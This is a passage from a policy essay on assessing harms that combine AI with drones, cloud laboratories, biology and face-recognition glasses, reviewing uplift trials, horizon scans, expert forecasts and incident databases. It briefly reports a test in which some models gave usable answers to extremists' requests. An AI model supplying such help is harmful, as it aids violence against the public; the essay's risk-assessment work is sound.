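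Active Site has said it intends to repeat the trial, but as of December 2026 no repeat with newer models appears to have been published. The only large laboratory trial therefore used models that are now more than a year old. Its result is still a useful baseline, because experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI, and most of those who made predictions expected models to help more than they did.

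The co-author also warns that trials may underestimate the danger. Their results depend partly on how well participants use the model, and people may take months to learn to use a new one well. Other developers may also build tools around it after the trial ends. The essay therefore recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since building reliable ones can take months. If a developer finds a problem after release, it can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers, but not on one that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, a trial every six months would therefore come too late.

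## Expert judgement in horizon scans, interviews and forecasts

Most combinations will never get a trial as large and expensive as Active Site's, so somebody has to choose a few to test, usually by relying on expert judgement. Expert judgement is also the only evidence available about combinations that nobody has built yet. Researchers collect it through horizon scans, interviews, surveys and forecasts. Forecasts are the easiest to check, because a forecast that gives a number and a date can be compared with what happens.

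### The steps of a horizon scan

A scan starts with a scope, since nobody can watch every technology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, chose the overlap between AI and the life sciences, which it calls AIxBio. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans*, it publishes a scan every six months for policymakers, biosecurity researchers and technology developers, and looks about three years ahead. This scope includes one combination of technologies but leaves out consumer drones and camera glasses, so a team that used it would probably miss a harm that needed either of them.

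The next step is to gather signals. NTI uses journal articles. It also uses preprints (papers released before peer review), model evaluations and company announcements, because new capabilities often appear in these sources first. However, companies have a reason to make their products sound impressive. Other scans may add incident reports.

Experts then help to interpret the signals. NTI consults roughly 10 to 20 people for each scan, some new and some returning. It published the first scan, Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, in March 2026. That scan drew on interviews and other contact with 21 experts from universities, industry and policy in late 2025. Inviting people back makes successive scans easier to compare, but it can carry the same assumptions from one scan to the next.

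Next, a team decides which signals matter most, often by scoring how likely each development is and how much difference it would make. NTI does not describe a separate step for this. Teran arranged the findings into trends and then into predictions for two periods, 6 to 18 months and 2 to 5 years ahead. Many of the predictions include the word "likely" but none has a probability, so readers can't tell which ones the experts were nearly sure about. There is also no count of how many experts held each view when they disagreed. For example, some thought biology already had enough data and needed better algorithms, while others thought the data were too messy and incomplete.

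Some scans also include scenarios, which are short descriptions of how things might turn out. In their study for the UK government, Dwyer and Brough asked workshop participants to imagine scenarios 5, 10 and 15 years ahead. NTI does not describe such a step, but Teran similarly considered what would happen if automated laboratories no longer needed staff. At present, a trained scientist might notice that an experiment looks dangerous and stop it. If nobody is in the room, that check disappears, even though no one decided to remove it. Testing the model or the robots would not reveal this, because neither ever provided the check.

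In the last step, a working group of experts comments on NTI's drafts and points out gaps before publication. Each new scan is also a chance to check the previous one, which is one advantage of repeating the exercise every six months.

### What NTI predicted about automated laboratories

In late 2025, laboratory robots were not widespread, and even advanced laboratories usually needed human help. Teran predicted that over the following 6 to 18 months, automated laboratories linked to language models would spread faster and move "towards fully automated rooms with zero human requirements". Some would begin to run closed loops, in which software designs a molecule, has robots make and test it, and uses the result to design the next one. Within two to five years, models would probably manage biological experiments at least as well as human experts.

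The short-term prediction is hard to prove wrong, because any improvement counts as progress towards a laboratory without people. Elsewhere in the same scan, Teran suggested that fully automated research might arrive within the next decade, a much longer period. A more useful prediction would name an experiment and a date by which a laboratory could complete it without human help.

The spring update, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), covered developments up to early April. Laboratory automation had advanced, but less than some people had expected. The GPT-5 project at Ginkgo was the main sign of progress, but experts described cloud laboratories as largely "monomodular", meaning they could automate particular procedures but not move between tasks as a human researcher does. Some experts also noticed a pause in efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools, possibly because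 Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious. If so, both engineering limits and company policy were holding back the combination of AI with other technologies.

This does not show that the first scan was wrong, because its 6-to-18-month period, counted from the interviews, had barely begun by April 2026 and runs until about the middle of 2027. Even so, Teran's predictions for the near future became more modest. They included further links between AI agents and laboratory equipment, but no longer included rooms without people. The main prediction for two to five years ahead was now a continuous cycle in which a biological model designs molecules, a laboratory tests them, and the model learns from the results. Such a system might remove the need for hands-on laboratory skill, so this is the most important prediction to follow for anyone who relies on that need as a safeguard.

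Teran also concluded that uplift trials are far more informative about biosecurity risk than written tests, because they measure whether a model's knowledge helps a real person. Several experts wanted something more basic, a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Nobody had set one, and without it a government can't know how to respond to even a good test result.

Even a scan published every six months goes out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about a week after the spring cut-off, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later, so Teran added a section on both.

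Teran later wrote that the advances in the spring scan may seem incremental individually but that their combined trajectory is significant. This may well be right, and it is the claim that matters most for combined harms, but it has the least evidence behind it. The two scans describe several pairings, such as language models with design tools or robots, but they don't estimate how much any pairing adds beyond its parts.

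### Twenty specialists and nine pairs

Dwyer and Brough asked 20 specialists which combinations would matter, which is harder than discussing one already chosen, as NTI's experts did. In January and February 2025, they interviewed 16 of the specialists for about an hour each and held a three-hour workshop with the other four. They asked open questions, such as which convergences were likely to be most important for cyber security.

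The specialists found this difficult. They mentioned 20 types of technology. All 20 fit into eight categories that NATO had already published, and 16 fit the European Union's list of critical technology areas. The match with NATO's categories proves little by itself, because they include "data" and "autonomy", which are broad enough to cover almost any digital technology. But many participants cited these documents themselves, and they were often reluctant to suggest combinations that nobody else had identified.

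Between them, they named nine pairs and no group of three or more. Five involved AI, which they paired with quantum technology, new communication networks, biotechnology, weapons, and industrial control systems. The other four were big data with blockchain, biotechnology with military processes, new materials with hardware, and quantum technology with face recognition.

I-XRAY is a useful comparison, because Nguyen and Ardayfio had demonstrated it only a few months earlier. The specialists' list of technologies included wearable devices and AI, and one of their pairs included face recognition, but nobody combined all three. Perhaps they didn't think of identifying strangers as a cyber security problem, although some mentioned privacy and that combined technologies could make domestic abuse easier.

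The experts did better with single technologies. Five foresaw that AI might find flaws in software, and according to Teran, Claude Mythos Preview could find previously unknown flaws in real programs by April 2026. They were less confident about timing. Some expected quantum technology to take more than 15 years to have an effect, but Dwyer and Brough note that Microsoft soon announced an advance that called this into question.

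The group was small, and all but one of the participants came from the research team's own professional network. Most had strong links to the UK and worked on cyber security, so they may have had little to say about technologies such as cloud laboratories. Dwyer and Brough call the group a convenience sample and warn against generalising from it. They also acknowledge that an hour was too short to discuss particular technologies in depth. The interviewers didn't give participants a list of technologies and ask them to work through the combinations. The study is therefore good evidence that open questions to specialists in one field won't produce a useful list, but weak evidence about what a more varied group could do with a better method.

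*Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a June 2025 discussion in Washington among a more varied group of more than 50 experts in AI, biology and policy. Several said that dangerous biological capabilities often emerge from whole systems, for example when people chain tools together or move between models, which makes the real risk harder to judge. One participant complained that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022. These are sensible observations, but assessors can't use a general warning about chains of tools to decide which chains to test.

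### Too many combinations for an interview

The 20 technologies on the list can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and adding one more would create another 20 pairs and 190 groups of three. Only three of the specialists' nine pairs clearly join two types on the list, or four if "weaponry" means the autonomous weapons that appear there. The others involve something that isn't on the list, such as blockchain. The specialists therefore covered about 2% of the possible pairs and none of the groups of three.

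Most of these combinations are probably unimportant, so low coverage isn't necessarily a failure. But nobody can tell which ones the experts considered and dismissed, and which never occurred to them. Working through an explicit list would solve that problem. At five minutes each, the pairs would take about 16 hours and the groups of three 95 hours. Split among 20 people, that is about five and a half hours each, which is feasible, but only one person would assess each combination.

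One of Dwyer and Brough's participants would probably object to this, having warned against "flat pack" futures exercises, which combine technological capabilities by formula and ignore the world around them. In this view, the future is more like a brownfield site, where builders have to work with what is already there. The criticism is fair, because someone who reads "AI and face recognition" on a list can't tell that the search service is cheap or that a stalker would want to use it. But a quick pass through the list only has to eliminate the obviously unimportant combinations. The rest would then need the fuller consideration that a scenario can provide.

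Assessors could also start from a harm instead of a list of technologies, and ask what might remove the bottlenecks to causing it. This produces a much shorter list, but it only works for harms that someone has already thought of.

Dwyer and Brough advise governments to pay more attention to technologies that are close to deployment than to early research, because their effects on security are easier to identify. They also suggest a long-term task force with members from several academic fields, industry and government, and continuing contact with the people who build the technologies. One participant said that "we shoot ourselves in the foot by considering emerging technologies individually".

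This advice suits harms that involve consumer products. Everything in I-XRAY was already available, so a group that followed only early research would have had little reason to examine it. But waiting until a product is nearly ready leaves less time to respond. The group would also have to compare each new product with older ones, since the kind of face search the students used was already about seven years old.

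Unlike a single round of interviews, a standing group can also keep a record of what it has considered. If it rejects a combination because one component is too expensive, it can look again when the price falls. Some of the participants saw a danger that task force members would reinforce one another's views. NTI's mixture of new and returning experts is a reasonable way to limit this.

### Grouping technologies by their expected effects

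An earlier project used the structured questions that the UK interviews lacked. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022), a study for the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), surveyed 30 experts on twelve military technologies in autumn 2021. The technologies included four uses of AI, two of quantum technology, hypersonic weapons, anti-satellite weapons and synthetic biology.

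For each technology, the experts rated how mature it was in the United States, Russia and China, and how mature it would be in 2030 and 2040. They then scored, from 0 to 5, its likely effects on arms race stability (the absence of incentives to build more or better nuclear weapons), crisis stability (the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first) and humanitarian principles in war. There were 54 questions per technology, and each expert assessed at least five technologies.

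The team used k-means clustering, an algorithm that groups items with similar scores, to find which technologies would have similar effects. It found five groups. The technologies in the group with the worst expected effects had few if any technical features in common. The experts expected all twelve technologies to be usable on the battlefield by 2040. They thought six would weaken all three things the survey asked about and the other six would have mixed effects.

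Favaro and colleagues conclude that policymakers who look at one technology at a time will overlook similar effects from very different sources. That is useful for someone planning a treaty, but it doesn't show how technologies interact. The experts scored each technology separately, and no survey question covered what would happen if an army used two together. In the worked example, A and B had equal effects alone whether they helped with different steps or the same one, so an algorithm would group them together either way. Yet the risk from the pair was about eight times as high when the steps were different.

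Asking about pairs directly would have been very demanding. Twelve technologies form 66 pairs, so asking the same 54 questions about each pair would have required 3,564 items instead of 648. The experts were already answering selectively, and supplied about 8,000 scores, less than half the number there would have been if everyone had answered every item.

The groups are also uncertain. The algorithm sorted twelve technologies into five groups, an average of two or three in each, and it had four times as many scores for each technology as there were technologies. This can make it hard to distinguish real groups from accidental ones. Favaro and colleagues ran several statistical checks and were satisfied with the results, but they say they chose the number of groups partly by trial and error. All the experts were based in Western Europe or North America, although many of the questions concerned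 Russia and China.

One finding suggests caution about expert consensus in general. For almost every technology, the experts disagreed more about how mature it was in 2021 than about how mature it would be later. Since people can't know the future better than the present, much of the agreement about later years may have come from the design of the survey, whose scale stopped at nine and whose questions stopped at 2040. Favaro and colleagues suspect that naming 2040 encouraged people to predict that everything would be ready by then.

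### Two forecasts that outcomes have tested

The Hamburg forecasts are for 2030 and cannot be checked until then, and NTI's predictions are too vague to score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run two surveys that asked more precise questions about AI and biology.

For the first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate forecasts. One question was when a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Most participants expected this after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, so the typical forecast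 was at least five years too late.

Experts and superforecasters both made this mistake. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, both groups thought that abilities of this kind would take until about 2030. The experts knew biology, since 78% had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work. They probably misjudged how fast the models were improving, which is a separate subject from biology.

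The second survey concerned the laboratory trial with 153 novices. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict, before the results were known, how many people in each trial group would complete all three core tasks. The table gives the median forecasts and the gain, which is the difference between the two medians.

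| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Biosecurity experts | Between the other two groups | Between the other two groups | Not given |
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* | *−1.4 points* |

Chance can't easily explain the error in the forecasts for novices with models. With so few successes, their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, but the forecast of 27% is well above that range and even the superforecasters' 16% is slightly above it. The overall forecast of 12% for people without models was within that group's plausible range of about 2% to 15%.

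The virologists did worst, mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with only the internet, which was more than 23 points too high. The gain they expected from the models was only two points larger than the superforecasters expected, so both groups were wrong about the models by about the same amount. Perhaps people who have done a task for years forget how hard it was to learn. The trial's designers had also been too optimistic about beginners.

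The ranking of the groups is uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between groups at the usual 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the same order appeared more than 75% of the time. This favours the superforecasters but doesn't prove that they are better at predicting laboratory work.

### How the results changed estimates of risk

Both surveys also asked about the risk of a large epidemic that people cause by accident or on purpose. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk of one that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team. The experts also thought that controls outside the model could greatly reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, they put the risk at 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies had measures to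 stop people from bypassing safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The median estimate in the second survey was again 0.3%, even though a model had by then matched the top team. One might have expected an estimate near 1.5%. The two surveys had different samples, and the second also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But these differences don't obviously explain why the estimate didn't rise fivefold. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's result. Others may have attached less importance to a written test once a model had passed it and no disaster had followed. Either way, people's predictions of what they would believe after an event may be a poor guide to what they believe once it happens.

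The median also doesn't show how widely respondents disagreed. In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 people answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. Their views also moved closer together, which Parry and colleagues rightly interpret as growing consensus. But people can converge by copying one another, so convergence is evidence of accuracy only if the information that caused it was good.

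The respondents thought that trials of this kind matter. If a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. But they expected only 7% of novices to succeed in a real repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

The forecasters overestimated the models once and may now be underestimating them. Their 7% forecast is very close to the result they had just seen. They also did not have the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues when they answered, which suggests that newer models give better advice.

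### Whether experts underrate components and overrate combinations

In these two studies, forecasters underestimated how well a model would do alone on a written test and overestimated how well people would do with models in a laboratory. This might mean that experts are too slow to recognise progress in a component and too quick to assume that it will make a combination succeed. The worked example suggests a reason, since someone who sees one step become much easier may forget about the bottlenecks in the others.

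Two cases can't establish this, because if forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, this particular pattern would appear by chance a quarter of the time. The studies also used different samples, and forecasters gave a date in one and a percentage in the other. Both studies concerned language models and biology, so they provide little evidence about drones or face recognition.

The trial is also an imperfect example of a combination, because everyone in it had a laboratory and the forecasters weren't asked what the laboratory would add. If, as the reanalysis suggests, the models failed novices partly because their advice was wrong, forecasters may also have overrated the models themselves, at least when beginners were asking the questions.

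A simpler explanation is that people underrate progress in software and overrate progress in the physical world. The Forecasting Research Institute's much broader 2022 tournament, with 169 experts and superforecasters, offers some support for this. Of its questions, 38 now have answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month.

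They made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. These technologies need factories, equipment and customers, and they also need several components to work together. Because they fit both explanations, the tournament can't distinguish between the two.

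Superforecasters and experts in the tournament were about equally accurate overall, and experts did better on AI, which casts doubt on the idea that superforecasters are generally better. Superforecasters may simply expect less change than other people do, which would make them more accurate when a trial finds little effect and less accurate when models improve quickly. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, so assessors should prefer it to the opinion of one prominent expert. But good short-term forecasters did not differ consistently from less accurate ones in their views about long-term risks, so a good record on questions like these is little help in deciding whose estimate of an epidemic to trust.

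The interviews point to a different error. Dwyer and Brough's specialists never mentioned any combinations of three technologies. People may overestimate combinations that are described to them but overlook the rest. Favaro and colleagues mention a well-known bias that could produce both effects, in which people judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. According to the Federation of American Scientists, participants at the Washington meeting also warned against overconfidence in both directions, because impressive answers from a model may not lead to real capability and today's bottlenecks may not last.

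Researchers could test the pattern directly by collecting a forecast for each condition before they run an experiment with all four, such as the harmless laboratory task suggested earlier. They could then calculate the interaction effect the forecasters expected and compare it with the real one. This would show whether the forecasters misjudged the effect of the model, the effect of the laboratory, or the interaction between the two.

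## Incident records and the real availability of drones and cloud laboratories

Only observation, not forecasts or trials, can establish whether people combine AI with another technology outside a test, and whether that technology is as cheap and easy to get as the scenario assumes. For drones, availability is much easier to establish than use with AI. Criminals and armed groups clearly use drones, but official counts seldom record whether AI helped. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo has shown that an AI model can work with a cloud laboratory, but it is much less clear who else could hire one.

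### Drones in prisons, wars and terrorist attacks

Some of the most regularly published figures on drone incidents come from prisons in England and Wales, where smugglers use drones to deliver contraband. Prison staff recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, about four a day, according to the annual digest of the prison and probation service, HMPPS (2026). This was down 13% from 1,712 the year before. An incident counts only if staff see the drone, and several drones seen at once count as one incident. HMPPS warns that a rise may only mean that staff are reporting more carefully, and a fall could also reflect a change in reporting.

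The number of incidents is also a poor guide to the number of smugglers. SEROCU, the police unit for organised crime in south-east England, linked two men to 136 suspected drone deliveries at 19 prisons between May and September 2024. If staff had seen and recorded every delivery, the pair would account for about 8% of that year's national total. Arresting one busy group could therefore lower the count noticeably, even if drones remained as easy to buy.

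Sightings also don't measure the harm very well. In February, the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, cited rising drone sightings in *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026) as one sign that the drug problem was getting worse. In July, HMPPS reported that sightings had fallen but drug finds had risen 1% to 26,630, the highest number in the series. Smugglers may have switched to other routes, or staff may have found a larger share of the drugs. Random drug tests can't show which explanation is right, because too few prisons carried out the required number. The figures may also become harder to track, since HMPPS does not intend to publish the digest again and is reviewing how it will publish its security statistics.

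Drone use has risen much faster in armed conflicts. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two counts of drone attacks in Colombia, one from the country's defence ministry and one from ACLED, which records political violence around the world.

| Drone attacks in Colombia | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 1 | 38 | 149 |
| Ministry of defence | 0 | 61 | 333 |

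Both counts show a rapid increase in attacks, but the ministry's figure for 2025 is more than twice ACLED's. Counting rules may explain part of the gap. In *How does ACLED code air- and drone strike events?*, ACLED (2026) explains that it counts all strikes by the same actors in the same place on the same day as one event, and that it classifies a strike during a gun battle as a battle. Under those rules, the gap would tend to widen as attacks became more frequent.

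Violent groups also use drones outside Colombia. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) attributes more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years to the jihadist group JNIM in the Sahel. It also cites ACLED's count of 16 drone incidents since 2014 involving Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), ten of them attacks. An earlier survey of open sources, *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, identified 1,122 incidents worldwide in which violent non-state groups used armed drones. These figures leave little doubt that such groups can get drones and use them repeatedly.

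Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) lists 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including those that failed or that the authorities stopped. There were 15 stabbings, 11 bombings, seven cases of arson, five shootings, two cases of property damage and one vehicle attack. Europol has no separate category for drones, so a drone attack could in principle be among the four attacks with no stated method, or be counted under another heading such as bombing. But Europol gives the weapon for all 12 of the attacks that lone actors completed, and none was a drone.

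Europol mentions drones mainly as something extremists were interested in and often featured in propaganda. Most of the attacks it counted were still simple, though it judges, perhaps rightly, that modern technology is making sophisticated attacks easier, even for individuals.

### Whether AI helped

None of these counts shows how many drone incidents involved AI, and the number would depend heavily on how AI involvement is defined. Even when a person flies the drone with a controller, many consumer models have built-in software that holds them steady or brings them back to their starting point. If that software counts as AI, most incidents probably involve AI, although nobody had to combine it with the drone. A language model used for planning would be a separate component, but a guard who sees a drone over a prison can't tell whether its owner consulted one. The counts do not identify any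 incident in which a separate AI model demonstrably contributed, and they were not designed to.

The evidence about planning comes from other cases. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, identifies at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. In *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, Broekaert and Webber (2025) report a notable rise in such use, based on their own database. They found that plotters used AI to learn, picture what they intended to do and refine their plans. Europol reports that extremists used AI for preliminary research, but gives no number.

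Dividing ICCT's eleven plots by Europol's 45 attacks would not give AI's share of attacks, because ICCT's figure covers a longer period and includes North America, and the two organisations use different definitions. The eleven plots are also not a count of cases that combined AI with drones, since a plotter who consults a chatbot may use another weapon, such as a knife.

The evidence for AI's role is often weak. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, discusses three incidents from 2025, in Las Vegas, New York and Pirkkala, Finland, and concludes that AI's specific effect is difficult to determine in any of its examples. Its evidence in the New York case is the arrested man's own claim to have used AI. For a Montreal case from August 2026, ICCT relies on a police allegation and notes that the details are not yet public.

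Even a complete chat history would not establish uplift. Broekaert and Webber point out that lone attackers have long used forums, social media and messaging apps to get the same sort of guidance. Some of the rise would also have happened even if chatbots made no difference, because more people now use them. If the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 10% to 30%, and plotters were like everyone else, the share of plotters who had used one would triple too.

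Researchers have also tested how readily models answer extremists' questions. According to the German broadcaster DW, the watchdog Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged 32% of the results usable. ICCT instead reports that a third of the models gave helpful answers in the same test. The difference matters because a few permissive models would be easier to deal with than a problem spread across all of them. Either way, this component test shows that answers are available, but not how many extremists ask for them or can act on them.

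Interviews can uncover uses that never reach an incident database. ICCT cites research at Cambridge University in which militants from Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, described using chatbots to improve their operations and said they "use it a lot". The militants may be exaggerating, and their accounts are hard to check. ISWAP, which broke away from Boko Haram, appears in the drone figures, so both technologies have probably reached the same conflict. Neither the interviews nor the drone counts show that anyone there has used the two together.

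There are theoretical reasons to expect such combinations. Broekaert and Clarke discuss the political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's theory that violent extremists are likely to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, on general sale and part of a group of new technologies that reinforce one another. They also mention the New Orleans attack of New Year's Day 2025, whose perpetrator used smart glasses while preparing. Smart glasses are one component of I-XRAY, but this case did not involve the full combination.

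CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* is more restrained, arguing that terrorist groups are often conservative about technology because they are short of resources and a failed experiment can be fatal. Both arguments can hold, since groups may avoid a combination until somebody else has made it work, then copy it quickly. ACLED's count of drone attacks in Colombia rose from one to 149 in two years, so a record with almost no incidents can be a poor predictor of how many will occur two years later.

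### How many cloud laboratories a customer could use

An April 2025 paper, summarised on RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page, gives an overview of 15 cloud laboratories around the world and discusses how the technology could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) also includes cloud laboratories among the new actors that create proliferation risks and make export controls harder to apply.

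The main reply is that cloud laboratories could become dangerous but are not yet widely available. Most of the 15 organisations seem to run their laboratories for their own use. In early 2026, a handful of companies sold remote experiments to outside scientists, and one was moving towards installing its software in clients' own buildings. Ginkgo had only just launched its service. Another provider's contracts reportedly started at more than $250,000 a year.

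Each provider also has its own software, and before a new customer can run an experiment, someone has to check that the equipment can do the work and then translate the experiment into instructions for it. The provider's staff usually help, so they have a chance to ask what the customer is trying to do. The effort is most worthwhile for large batches of similar experiments, such as GPT-5's thousands of protein recipes, and much less so for a project in which every step is different.

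These two positions are compatible, because RAND counted laboratories that exist and the reply counts laboratories that outsiders can hire. The smaller number better indicates what someone without a laboratory could do today. The larger one helps indicate how quickly that could change, since a company with a working internal laboratory could start selling access without building another.

Neither number measures how many of these laboratories an untrained person could use with a model and no help from staff, which matters most for a combined harm. There may be none, since the GPT-5 project relied heavily on Ginkgo's staff. A scenario in which a novice orders a complete project online therefore assumes a service that providers do not appear to offer.

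The small supply of cloud laboratories limits how many people can try to misuse one, but a single provider with weak checks might be enough for a determined customer. A high price deters a student more than a well-funded group. Counting cloud laboratories also leaves out companies whose staff run experiments for customers by hand, so it doesn't measure how much laboratory work people can outsource.

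Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and a provider could launch a new service within months. Since June 2026, RAND has listed a continuously updated observatory that assesses the misuse capabilities of AI biological tools. Cloud laboratories need a similar observatory that records who sells access, at what price and with how much help from staff. This record would be easy to compile while there are so few providers, and they could also report how many customers they had turned away.

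### How incident databases record a combination

An incident database could show which technologies people use together, depending on its categories. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents based on news articles. One entry, *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses*, describes I-XRAY as a system that used Meta's glasses and face recognition to identify strangers. The summary doesn't mention the language model or the public records that supplied addresses.

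The entry has separate fields for the industries involved, the people affected, the types of harm and the AI system's task. Some fields contain several answers. The harm field lists human rights, psychological harm and damage to reputation, and the task field lists "Recognition/object detection" and "Other". "Other" might refer to the language model, but a reader can't tell. Someone who searched the database for incidents involving both face recognition and a language model could easily miss I-XRAY. No field lists I-XRAY's components or shows which ones were necessary.

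The monitor classes I-XRAY as a harm that has already happened, because the students identified people without their consent. That is defensible, but it puts a demonstration whose code the students withheld in the same class as deliberate abuse. An AI system wrote the explanation for this classification, and the OECD states that entries do not represent its official views.

A second entry, OECD's *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), covers the activities of several groups and individuals in one record, so counting entries does not give the number of attacks. The explanation, again written by AI, calls AI's role "pivotal" because chatbots provided information that people used in attacks. This is a much stronger claim than GNET's conclusion that the effect is difficult to determine. To call the role pivotal, an assessor would need some reason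 to think that the attackers could not have found equivalent information elsewhere.

If a gunfight, a grenade attack and looting happen together, the conflict database ACLED records an armed clash and leaves the rest to a written note. Its category for air and drone strikes contains only strikes that occurred without other fighting. ACLED explains that anyone who wants a full picture of such strikes must also search the notes on battles and intercepted weapons. Details such as the type of drone appear only when a source reported them, and ACLED advises against using them to study trends. These rules are sensible for counting battles without double counting, but they make the data hard to use for studying combinations, because an event with several parts is recorded under only one category.

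Suppose investigators examine 200 harmful events, of which 50 involved an AI model but no drone, 30 involved a drone but no AI model, 20 involved both and 100 involved neither. If the database allows only one technology per event and the shared cases are filed under "drone", it will list 50 AI events and 50 drone events, with no record that any event involved both.

With all four numbers, an analyst can calculate

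(20 × 100) / (50 × 30) = 1.33.

This resembles the ratio used earlier for factorial trials, and a value above 1 could mean that each technology makes the other more dangerous. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate interactions this way from cases alone. The method works only if harmful events are rare and the two exposures are unrelated in the wider population. People who like new gadgets are probably more likely both to own a drone and to use a chatbot, which would raise the ratio even if neither technology affected the other. The analyst would also need to know how many people had each technology and did no harm, which incident databases don't record.

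A better record would list every component, what each one did and whether something else could have replaced it. It would also state how good the evidence is. A suspect's boast, a police allegation, a recovered chat history and a court's finding are all reasons to record AI involvement, but they should not count equally.

### Why a lack of incidents proves little

A combined harm can go unrecorded even when several people have seen part of it. An AI developer may notice suspicious conversations on its own service, but it usually can't see whether the user owns a drone or has hired a laboratory. Developers' published misuse reports are therefore better evidence about the model than about the combination. The police may recover the drone without finding the conversation, and if the person ran a downloaded model on a private computer, there may be no company record of it. Laboratory staff who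 turn away a worrying customer may never learn whether a model helped write the request.

People who leave digital traces are also easier to catch. Europol, for example, describes two young men in Belgium whom the authorities detected through their internet searches. Such people's devices are more likely to contain evidence of AI use, so AI use may be more common among known plots than among all plots. A careful stalker who identified people with smart glasses and face search would leave much less evidence, and the victims might never know how they were identified.

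Publicity also distorts the record. I-XRAY is in the OECD monitor because two students made a video and reporters wrote about it. AI makes a crime more newsworthy, which gives police and journalists a reason to mention a chatbot that played a minor part. An ordinary smuggling flight rarely attracts the same attention. These biases work in opposite directions, so assuming that the true number is higher than the recorded one does not correct for them.

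Incident records can miss combined harms entirely. If 20 such harms occurred and investigators had a 10% chance of recognising each one, there would be about a 12% chance that they recognised none. Small samples also leave the true share of combined harms uncertain. If someone had checked all 45 attacks reported by Europol and found that none combined an AI model with a drone, the upper 95% confidence bound on the true share would still be 6.4%, even assuming those attacks were a fair sample.

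For very rare harms, the absence of an incident is almost uninformative. For example, the experts' median forecast for a large human-caused epidemic is 0.3% a year, or 1.5% with a more capable model. The chance of ten years passing without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which rate is right, even though one is five times the other.

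A lack of recorded cases is much better evidence when the event would be common and someone has looked for it properly. Prison staff already recover some of the drones they see. If investigators examined a representative sample of 300 recovered drones and found no sign that a separate AI model had helped with any of the flights, they could be fairly confident that the true share was below about 1%, provided their examination would normally have revealed such help.

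## Who has to assess the combination under current rules

AI developers, laboratories and the police may each see only one part of a combined harm. A law or company policy could require someone to assess the parts together, so laws and policies are good evidence of what anyone assesses. The table lists the main duties in the EU and the United States at the end of 2026.

| Combination | Who must check the model | Who must check the adjacent technology | Who must check the two together |
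|---|---|---|---|
| AI and face-identifying glasses | Developers of the most advanced models, for severe harms only | In the EU, the company that processes the faces | In the EU, a company that sells the finished product; usually nobody if users assemble it |
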